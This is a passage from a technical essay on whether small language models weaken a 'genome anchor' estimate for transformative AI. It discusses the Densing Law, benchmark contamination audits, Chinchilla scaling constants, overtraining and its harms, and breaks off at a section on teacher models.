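Pairs of models can be cherry-picked, so showing a trend requires a common measure. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called capability density. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a model trained in a standard way would need to match its score, and its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a standard 12-billion-parameter model has a density of 3.

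Measuring the effective size takes two steps, because the standard models are too small to do well on the tests. First, Xiao and colleagues trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and measured their loss on worked answers to the test questions. (GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning steps.) They fitted the usual form of scaling law to the results:

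L = a / N^p + b / D^q

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants fitted to the data. The second step links loss to test score with an S-shaped curve, which is flat where models do no better than guessing and again near the highest possible score. The points for this curve come from well-trained models with at least half a billion parameters.

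To find a model's density, one reads the loss that corresponds to its score off the second curve, then solves the first equation for N with D fixed at D₀, one trillion tokens:

effective size = (a / (L − b / D₀^q))^(1/p)

Xiao and colleagues calculated the densities of 29 downloadable models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024 the densest models were at about 3. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date gave a doubling time of 95 days. The later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Under this law, a model with half the parameters can match today's best models about three and a half months later.

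The fit relies on strong assumptions. Effective sizes above 828 million parameters are extrapolations, although the second curve correctly predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. The fit also assumes that every reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more gets a higher density even if it is no better in any other way. This matters a lot because the first Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. They also develop the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest on their measure.

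The test scores also have to measure ability accurately, and Xiao and colleagues concede that many developers now add practice questions to their training data. Partly for this reason, they left out instruction-tuned models. They also did not count gains from long reasoning.

The law's halving time of 3.5 months looks too short for small models since 2024. Qwen2.5 32B scored 70% on MMLU-Pro in September 2024. Halving its size every 3.5 months would give a model of about 280 million parameters with the same score by September 2026. The smallest model in the table above to score 70% is MiniCPM5-2B, which is nine times that size. Qwen3.5-0.8B is nearly three times the predicted size and scores 42%. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five tests in the fit, but it is a harder version of one of them, and the newer models have an advantage from long reasoning that the law does not include.

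A larger sample also supports the faster rate, but it isn't fully independent of the Densing Law. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used scores for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He found that the size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year, which means halving every 3.6 months. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so most of that year was probably 2024, which the Densing Law also covers, and the two studies share some tests.

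Puri's measure is also easier to shift without further progress. For each date, he took all the models above a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. That size falls if hobbyists upload hundreds of slightly altered copies of one good small model. Puri adds that many people suspect developers of tuning models to do well on such leaderboards.

### From the frontier to a gaming card

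In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how many months pass between a frontier model reaching a given score and a downloadable model that runs on one gaming graphics card matching it. The card's memory limits the model's size. With parameters rounded to 4 bits and some memory set aside for the text being processed, Nvidia's RTX 4090 holds a model of about 28 billion parameters, and its successor, the RTX 5090, holds one of about 40 billion. Epoch AI fitted one line to the best scores of models within the limit and another to the best scores of all models, then took the average distance between them.

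| Measure | Average lag, months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users choose between two models' answers) | 12.4 |

The lag is longest where people judge the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. These lags are for models of up to 40 billion parameters, fifty times Cotra's figure for the genome, so they understate the lag for models small enough to bear on the anchor. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to reach 70% on MMLU-Pro was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and the first to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond was o1 in December 2024. MiniCPM5-2B reached 70% on the two tests 30 and 21 months later, respectively.

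The lag also depends on hardware. When the RTX 5090 replaced the 4090, the size limit rose by more than 40%, which would have shortened the lag even if models of a given size had not improved. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months for the period since January 2026, but it covers downloadable models of any size, most of which would not fit on a gaming card.

### Why the trends must slow

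If the number of parameters needed for a task halved every 3.5 months forever, a task that takes 8 billion today would take a single parameter in under ten years. A parameter holds only a few bits, so the decline has to stop at the number needed to hold the information the task requires. The anchor's architecture reading is a claim about where that limit lies for the work of a transformative model, and neither trend provides evidence about it.

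The density measure fails well before then. As a model's loss approaches b / D₀^q, the lowest loss that any reference model could reach on a trillion tokens, the denominator in the formula for effective size approaches zero and the effective size goes to infinity. Below that loss, effective size is undefined. Researchers can switch to harder tests, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, but then they are measuring a different trend.

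The supply of training text is limited too. Meta increased its training data more than tenfold in the 14 months between the first Llama models and Llama 3. Two more increases like that would take it past a quadrillion tokens, and Tsinghua University says public data is already barely growing fast enough to meet demand.

The lag Epoch AI reports cannot keep shrinking either. On LM Arena, the best models that can run on a gaming graphics card gained 125 points a year, while frontier models gained 80. If both rates continued, the gaming-card models would eventually overtake the frontier, which is impossible because the frontier includes the best models of any size. Small models also improve quickly partly because they learn from the outputs of larger ones, which they can do only while the larger ones stay ahead.

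There may be no upward trend in factual knowledge to extrapolate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 downloadable models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall. If the Densing Law had applied, accuracy at a fixed model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

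## Contaminated and overfitted benchmark scores

GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro have been public since 2024 or earlier, so any model released from 2025 onwards could have trained on their questions. A score is relevant to the genome anchor only if it measures how well a model handles problems that were not in its training data, because memorizing the answers to a few hundred questions does not show how many parameters general competence takes.

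### How a score can exceed ability

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The simplest case is an exact copy. Developers collect trillions of tokens of training text from public websites, where people post tests along with worked solutions. Many developers search this text for long runs of words that also occur in well-known tests, and delete the matches.

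Such filters miss test questions that have been reworded, translated or given new numbers. Synthetic data, which one language model writes to train another, makes such misses more likely. A teacher model that has been trained on a test can write variants of its questions without anyone intending it to, and the student model is then trained on questions very close to the originals.

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on anything like its questions, by using the scores to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one that does best on GPQA-Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so the standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.5 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would be about 6.5 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real bias would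 be smaller.

Tuning to a test can also exploit marking that accepts wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic marking, cites an attack on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to software projects. In 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed. The attack searched for such patches deliberately, so ordinary models presumably pass with wrong patches less often, but the result is still a reason for some caution about MiniCPM5-2B's score on this test.

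Being small does not protect a model from these problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each contains about ten bits of information, and a year's 30 answers contain about 300. At two bits per parameter, 150 parameters could store them. Even with a generous allowance for recognizing the questions, they would take up a negligible part of a billion-parameter model.

Small models also have more to gain from leaked test problems. A frontier model can solve nearly every school arithmetic problem without having seen it, so a leak adds little to its score. Training a small model mostly on one kind of problem can also raise one score a great deal, while narrowing the model's abilities in ways the chosen test does not measure. Hunyuan 4B's uneven results on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are what one would expect from such training, though they don't prove it.

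### School arithmetic, rewritten

OpenAI published GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and kept them private. They matched the new test, GSM1k, to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

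The GSM1k problems closely matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others, working under a time limit, solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems. If a model scores lower on GSM1k, it is therefore unlikely to be because the problems are harder.

Yi-6B-Chat's score fell the most, from 43.7% to 35.7%. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus improved by two points. In most model families with several sizes, the small model's score fell more than the large one's.

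| Family | Smaller model: points lost | Larger model: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yi Chat | 6B: 8.0 | 34B: 3.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B: 6.2 | 70B: 1.4 |
| Xwin-Math | 7B: 6.0 | 70B: 3.4 |
| Phi-3, short context | mini: 4.0 | medium: 2.0 |
| Phi-3, long context | mini: 1.1 | medium: 4.4 |
| Gemma | 2B: 1.5 | 7B: 4.3 |

Each loss has a standard error of one to two points, so no single row is strong evidence. Gemma 2B scored only 18.5% on the old test, so its score could not fall far, but the long-context Phi-3 models show the opposite pattern for no obvious reason. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. They thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone, and more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

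Leaked questions explain only part of the losses in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since a high probability is a sign that the model has seen the text. The rank correlation between this probability and the loss in accuracy was 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was one of the most overfitted models, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. It was trained with a second model that graded its reasoning step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grader leaked correct solutions to the test. The Llemma models lost almost no accuracy, although their training data contains a few GSM8K questions.

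In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 53.0% on the originals and averaged 41.4% on the new versions. GPT-4o scored 95.0% and 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, and so would harder arithmetic, although the new numbers were kept in ranges close to the original ones.

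Critics objected that a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant after allowing for this error. GSM1k is better evidence of contamination because it compares more than a thousand questions on each side.

The templates are more informative about difficulty. On the original questions, Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% and GPT-4o scored 95.0%. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to each problem, Phi-3.5-mini fell to 44.8% and GPT-4o to 88.0%. Contamination need not explain the wider gap, because models of very different ability can both score well on an easy test.

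### Completing truncated questions

Both audits tested models from 2024 or earlier. The clearest evidence for somewhat newer models comes from competition mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Qwen2.5-7B, % | Llama 3.1 8B, % |
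|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in September 2024, can recall problems from earlier tests but not from the two tests published afterwards. Contamination is very likely the explanation. With the last 40% of each problem's text removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

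The Qwen model could therefore be answering about half of MATH-500 from memory, though it might be able to solve those problems even if it had never seen them. Wu and colleagues report similar recall for the later Qwen3 family, which includes two of the models in the earlier table of scores. They tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether Qwen3 has also memorized GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro.

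### Gains from random rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve a small model's mathematics. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, according to the paper's conference version, so random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

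Part of the gain reflects a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that putting questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training.

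The rest may come from a quirk of the training algorithm, which discourages any update that moves a token's probability by more than about 20%. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. If the probability drifts below 0.68, random rewards on average push it back up. But no probability can exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit and there is no matching push down. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets little push either way. So random rewards make a model more likely to write whatever it was already very likely to write.

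Researchers disagree about what that was in Qwen's case. Shao and colleagues suggest it was a useful habit of reasoning in computer code. Wu and colleagues think it was remembered answers, and tested this with randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer.

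This shows that a small model can learn something real from correct rewards, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues report that typical token probabilities on the longer arithmetic problems were about 0.5, where the quirk has almost no effect. Random rewards would therefore have failed on those problems even if contamination played no part in the MATH-500 result.

Other experiments suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and incorrect rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the effects differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the strings. The strings contain no question to remember, so the instruction itself must have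 elicited some general way of answering.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a weaker defence, that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But the concern is about the test problems, and the paper notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, but add that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025.

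If random rewards brought out a method the model already had, then that ability fits into 7 billion parameters, and the higher score is the fairer one to use in testing the anchor. If they brought out remembered answers, the gain has no value as evidence.

### Contests held after training

New contests avoid most of these problems, because nobody can train a model on questions that do not exist yet. Programming contests work too, as in the test of the small model VibeThinker-3B on new LeetCode problems. But a contest is new only to models finished before it took place. MiniCPM5-2B came out in September 2026, about seven months after the AIME 2026 problems became public, so its score of 86.5% could still be contaminated.

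New contest problems can also be familiar, because contest writers reuse the same types of question. If a model is trained on decades of past contests, its training data includes most of these types. Solving a new problem of a familiar type is a real skill, but a narrower one than solving unfamiliar problems, which a transformative model would have to do.

The other weakness is size. AIME has two papers of 15 questions a year. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

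√(p(1 − p) / n)

MiniCPM5-2B scored 86.5% on 30 questions. The standard error of that score is 6.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. For a score near 50%, the margin is 18 points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points at 86.5% would take about 500 questions, or more than 16 years of contests.

Developers usually average over many attempts at each problem, which helps less than one might expect. Let q be the model's chance of solving a given problem, which varies from problem to problem. With k attempts at each of n problems, the variance of the average score is

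(variance of q + average of q(1 − q) / k) / n

More attempts shrink only the second term. If a model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails the others, that term is already close to zero and the margin stays near 12 points. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates confidence intervals over problems rather than attempts and uses 90 AIME problems. That many problems would cut the margin to about 7 points, but models are most likely to have seen the older ones.

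The margin for the difference between two models is even wider. For MiniCPM5-2B and the Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, it is about 17 points, or somewhat less because both answered the same questions. The two-point gap between them is well within that margin, so the smaller model could be well behind or slightly ahead. The 46-point gap between that Gemma model and Gemma 4 E4B is far too large to be due to chance.

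### Correcting Phi-2's score

Phi-2 shows how much a correction can change. Zhang and colleagues measured its score as 56.6% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 50.4% on the 1,205 of GSM1k. The pooled score is 53.6%, so the calculation is:

- **Inflation:** 56.6 − 50.4 = 6.2 points
- **Standard error:** √(0.536 × 0.464 × (1/1319 + 1/1205)) = 2.0 points
- **95% range for the inflation:** roughly 2 to 10 points
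- **Corrected score:** 50.4%, give or take 2.8 points

About a ninth of the original score was inflation. The true share may be a little higher, since GSM1k seems slightly easier than GSM8K. The 11.6-point drop on GSM-Symbolic has a much larger error, so it is compatible with this estimate.

Llama 2 70B, which has 26 times as many parameters as Phi-2, scored 55.2% on the old test and 54.4% on the new one. Switching to the new test moves Phi-2 from one point ahead of Llama 2 70B to four points behind, which is enough to overturn a claim that the small model had caught up. Phi-2 still comes close with far fewer parameters.

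The same proportion may not apply to other models or tests, but it gives a rough basis for judging the scores of 2026. Taking a ninth off MiniCPM5-2B's 70.8% on MMLU-Pro leaves 63%. Llama 3.1 8B, with three times as many parameters, scored 48% in 2024. Inflation would have to make up about a third of MiniCPM5-2B's score, three times the proportion for Phi-2, to account for its whole lead, even if Llama's score were not inflated at all. Llama's score is probably inflated too, since the Llama 3 8B models lost five or six points on GSM1k.

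## Training small models on far more text than is compute-optimal

Even allowing generously for inflated scores, small models have improved a great deal since 2023, partly because they learn from more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly two thousand. Researchers call Llama 3 8B's kind of training overtraining, because it goes far beyond the amount of text that makes the best use of a training budget. Overtraining has helped small models, but the formula that describes the gain also implies a limit to it.

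### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to split a fixed amount of training computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the losses to a formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- **E** is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have.
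- **A / N^α**, the size term, is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- **B / D^β**, the data term, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The best available constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters gets about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β percent. The best split is where the two changes cancel:

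α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving for D gives 17 billion tokens for a model with 750 million parameters (23 per parameter) and 1.3 trillion tokens for a model with 72 billion parameters (18 per parameter). The ratio barely changes with size because α and β are nearly equal, which leads to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but at most a quarter of the training data. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

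They had estimated the best split in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with this rule, but the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and traced the discrepancy to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them up and so stopped before it reached the best fit. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 also inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods.

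The figure of 20 tokens per parameter still depends on the training text and the estimation method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget range from 40 to 73 billion parameters, which correspond to 60 and 18 tokens per parameter.

### Why developers depart from the rule

The rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal for nothing else. Developers also pay each time somebody uses the model, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimized the total:

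total FLOP = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

Suppose a developer wants the loss of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through the model. With the corrected constants, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the same loss after training on 577 billion tokens, compared with 260 billion for the larger model. Training the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP instead of 2.0 × 10²², but running it takes 2.8 × 10²² instead of 5.2 × 10²², so total compute falls by 28%. Sardana and colleagues, using the original constants, put the reduction at 17% for the same case.

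*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the incentive to train small models on more text is even stronger if a model makes many attempts at each problem, because every attempt uses additional compute.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
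| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2 | 290 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 8 | 890 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 | 1,900 | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | up to 36 | up to 60,000 | up to 3,000 |

Llama 3 8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters is no longer unusual. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026) collected the sizes and token counts of 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

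The figure for Qwen3-0.6B is less certain, because Alibaba reports about 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family as a whole, and the smallest model may have seen fewer. Even if it saw only a tenth of that text, its ratio of tokens to parameters would be 300 times the compute-optimal ratio.

These ratios matter for the genome anchor because Cotra's formula also includes a data requirement. In her worked example, a model with 750 million parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, or 27 per parameter, which happens to be close to Hoffmann's 20. Llama 3 8B was trained on 70 times as much data per parameter as in Cotra's example, and Qwen3-0.6B may have been trained on 2,000 times as much.

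Capable small models are therefore evidence that good settings of a few billion parameters exist, but not that training can find them with as little data as the anchor assumes. Developers overtrain to save money, so their token counts are not the minimum needed to reach a given capability. Still, if the anchor's model needed a hundred times as many years-long data points as Cotra allowed, the median training estimate would rise from 3 × 10³³ to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

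### The floor set by model size

As the amount of training text grows without limit, the data term shrinks to zero and the loss approaches E + A / N^α, which more text cannot lower.

| Parameters, billions | Size term | Lowest possible loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.395 | 2.21 | 10.9% |
| 8 | 0.173 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 700 | 0.037 | 1.85 | 15.7% |

The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that come next. Even with unlimited text, a genome-sized model still has a loss 0.36 higher than that of a model with 700 billion parameters.

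According to the formula, today's small models are already close to the lowest loss they can reach at their size. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which brings its data term down to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for a compute-optimal model of that size. Ten times as much text would lower its loss by less than 0.02.

The floor can also be expressed in parameters. In a compute-optimal model, the data term is α/β, or 0.95, times the size term. A smaller model with unlimited text has only a size term, so the two have equal loss when

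(N_large / N_small)^α = 1 + α/β

With the corrected constants, a model can do no better than a compute-optimal one 6.8 times its size, however much text it is trained on. For a model with 750 million parameters, the limit is the performance of a compute-optimal model with about 5 billion.

### How certain the floor is

Sardana and colleagues looked for such a limit by training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss never stopped falling, and they concluded that there was no evidence for a critical size below which a model cannot match a larger one. But only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Under the formula, loss falls ever more slowly toward a floor without levelling off. Even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, that model's data term is 0.07, so its loss should still have been falling even if the limit exists.

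Sardana and colleagues' runs are more useful for checking the formula's constants. When they fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much very long training would help. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) report in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that Hoffmann's runs stopped at 341 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained at more than five times that ratio.

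Kricheli and colleagues also explain why many other fits are unreliable. If every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size and data terms rise and fall together, so very different pairs of values for A and B fit equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. Hoffmann's runs covered a wide enough range of ratios to avoid the worst of this problem.

The formula's shape may be wrong as well. It adds the two terms, so more text always helps by the same amount whatever the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a formula in which the terms interact mostly extrapolates better. Huang and colleagues reached a similar result with

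L = E + [(A / N^α)^q + (B / D^β)^q]^(1/q)

They found q to be about 3.7, so the larger term largely determines the loss. With unlimited text, the loss predicted by this formula also falls only to E + A / N^α, though with different constants.

| Fit | Size term at 0.75 billion | At 8 billion | At 700 billion | Largest compute-optimal model that 0.75 billion parameters can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
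| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5 billion |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 17 billion |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 3 billion |

These fits use different text, so the numbers are best compared within each row. The figures at 700 billion parameters are long extrapolations, especially for Huang and colleagues, whose largest fitted model had 271 million. But all three fits have a floor, and the corrected Chinchilla constants put a genome-sized model closer to the largest models than the other two fits do.

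The fits also suggest that more text alone did not produce the gains described earlier. MiniCPM5-2B matched a model 13 times its size on MMLU-Pro, and under two of the three fits, even unlimited text could not make up for that difference in size. The larger model was probably also trained on more text than is compute-optimal, which makes the match harder to explain by text alone.

Better methods can change the floor for a given parameter count, because the constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way on one body of text. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a contest of the same name that OpenAI opened in March 2026. Each entry had to fit its code and compressed weights into 16 megabytes, about a fiftieth of the genome's size, and train in under ten minutes. In six weeks the best verified loss fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte of text.

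Giving the model more preceding text during scoring, which doesn't change the weights, accounted for 0.032 of that gain. Some of the gain came from storing each parameter in six bits instead of eight, which left room for more parameters. The models also trained for only ten minutes, so they were far from what they could reach with unlimited text. Still, the contest shows that a fixed number of bytes can hold a better language model than the first good attempt suggests.

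Under the architecture reading of the anchor, the floor is modest evidence that 750 million parameters are not enough. The floor applies to networks that use each parameter about once per token. The anchor's model would use each parameter millions of times a second, and the formula doesn't account for this reuse.

### Why a higher loss need not mean less ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with solving problems, so the same gap in loss can reflect different weaknesses. Suppose the whole gap of 0.36 between the smallest and largest models in the first floor table came from one token in ten, mainly names, dates and other facts. The small model would then give the correct token about a thirty-sixth of the probability that the large one does on those tokens, but would be equally good on the rest, including every step of a calculation. It could look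 up the facts it was missing. Looking things up would not help if the same gap came from the steps of difficult arguments.

A small model can do much better on tests than its predicted loss would suggest. The formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and at least 2.08 for any model with 2.5 billion parameters. Yet MiniCPM5-2B, a model of that size, scores 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, higher than Chinchilla's score on the easier MMLU. Better training text may have lowered the minimum loss for MiniCPM5-2B. But the model also reasons at length before it answers and was trained to imitate specialist models, and its score may be somewhat inflated.

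Loss is a better guide when models differ only in size and amount of text. Sardana and colleagues scored their models on a large set of tests and found that the average score followed loss closely. Near the bottom of the loss range, the same fall in loss brought a larger rise in the score. This is a reason to take the floor seriously for models trained only to predict text, though most of the models in this comparison had further training.

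### Repeating the same text

A genome-sized model is unlikely to run out of ordinary text. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, it would need 7.5 trillion tokens, half of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Good text on a narrow subject such as advanced mathematics is much scarcer, and developers often train on it several times.

Huang and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 134 million parameters, four passes through the same text are worth one pass through 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text. In their fit, repeated text loses value more slowly when there is more unique text per parameter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that repeated or paraphrased text loses value faster at high ratios of tokens to parameters and in larger models.

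The formulas may explain some of this disagreement. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* starts from the formula that adds the two terms. If that formula overestimates how much fresh text would help a model near its floor, repeated text will look worse than it should, even if fresh text would have helped little more. Either way, a small model that has already seen thousands of tokens per parameter has little to gain from another pass.

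### Harm from overtraining

After training a model on general text, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more general training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with saved copies from many points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. After they fine-tuned both on instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on tests of general ability.

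The harm to OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Many small models are now trained on well over 2,500 tokens per parameter.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can reduce a heavily trained model's performance by more than the extra text had improved it.

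Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from fine-tuning rose sharply only when its developers began lowering the rate. Rofin and colleagues concede that this evidence is partly correlational. The amount of text seems to matter as well, because Springer's small models all ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were more fragile.

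Developers can limit the harm by fine-tuning in smaller steps, but the model may then learn the new task less well. This trade-off complicates the comparison with a genome, because a genome encodes something good at learning.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits may also harm overtrained models more. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the loss added by rounding grows with the amount of training text, and that beyond some point more text makes the rounded model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that the added loss grows roughly as the amount of training text to the power 0.53, so ten times as much text multiplies the added loss by about 3.4.

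The learning rate complicates this result too. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* used copies saved during training, when the learning rate was falling as the token count rose. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) separated the two effects by training a 160-million-parameter model on various amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, and lowering the rate at the end of each run. Rounding to 4 bits did about the same damage in every case. That experiment stopped at 625 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't show what happens at the ratios of current small models.

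The answer affects which models count as genome-sized. MiniCPM5-2B fits into the genome's 750 megabytes only if its parameters are rounded to two or three bits each, and its published scores are not evidence that it would do as well after such severe rounding.

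## Learning from larger teacher models

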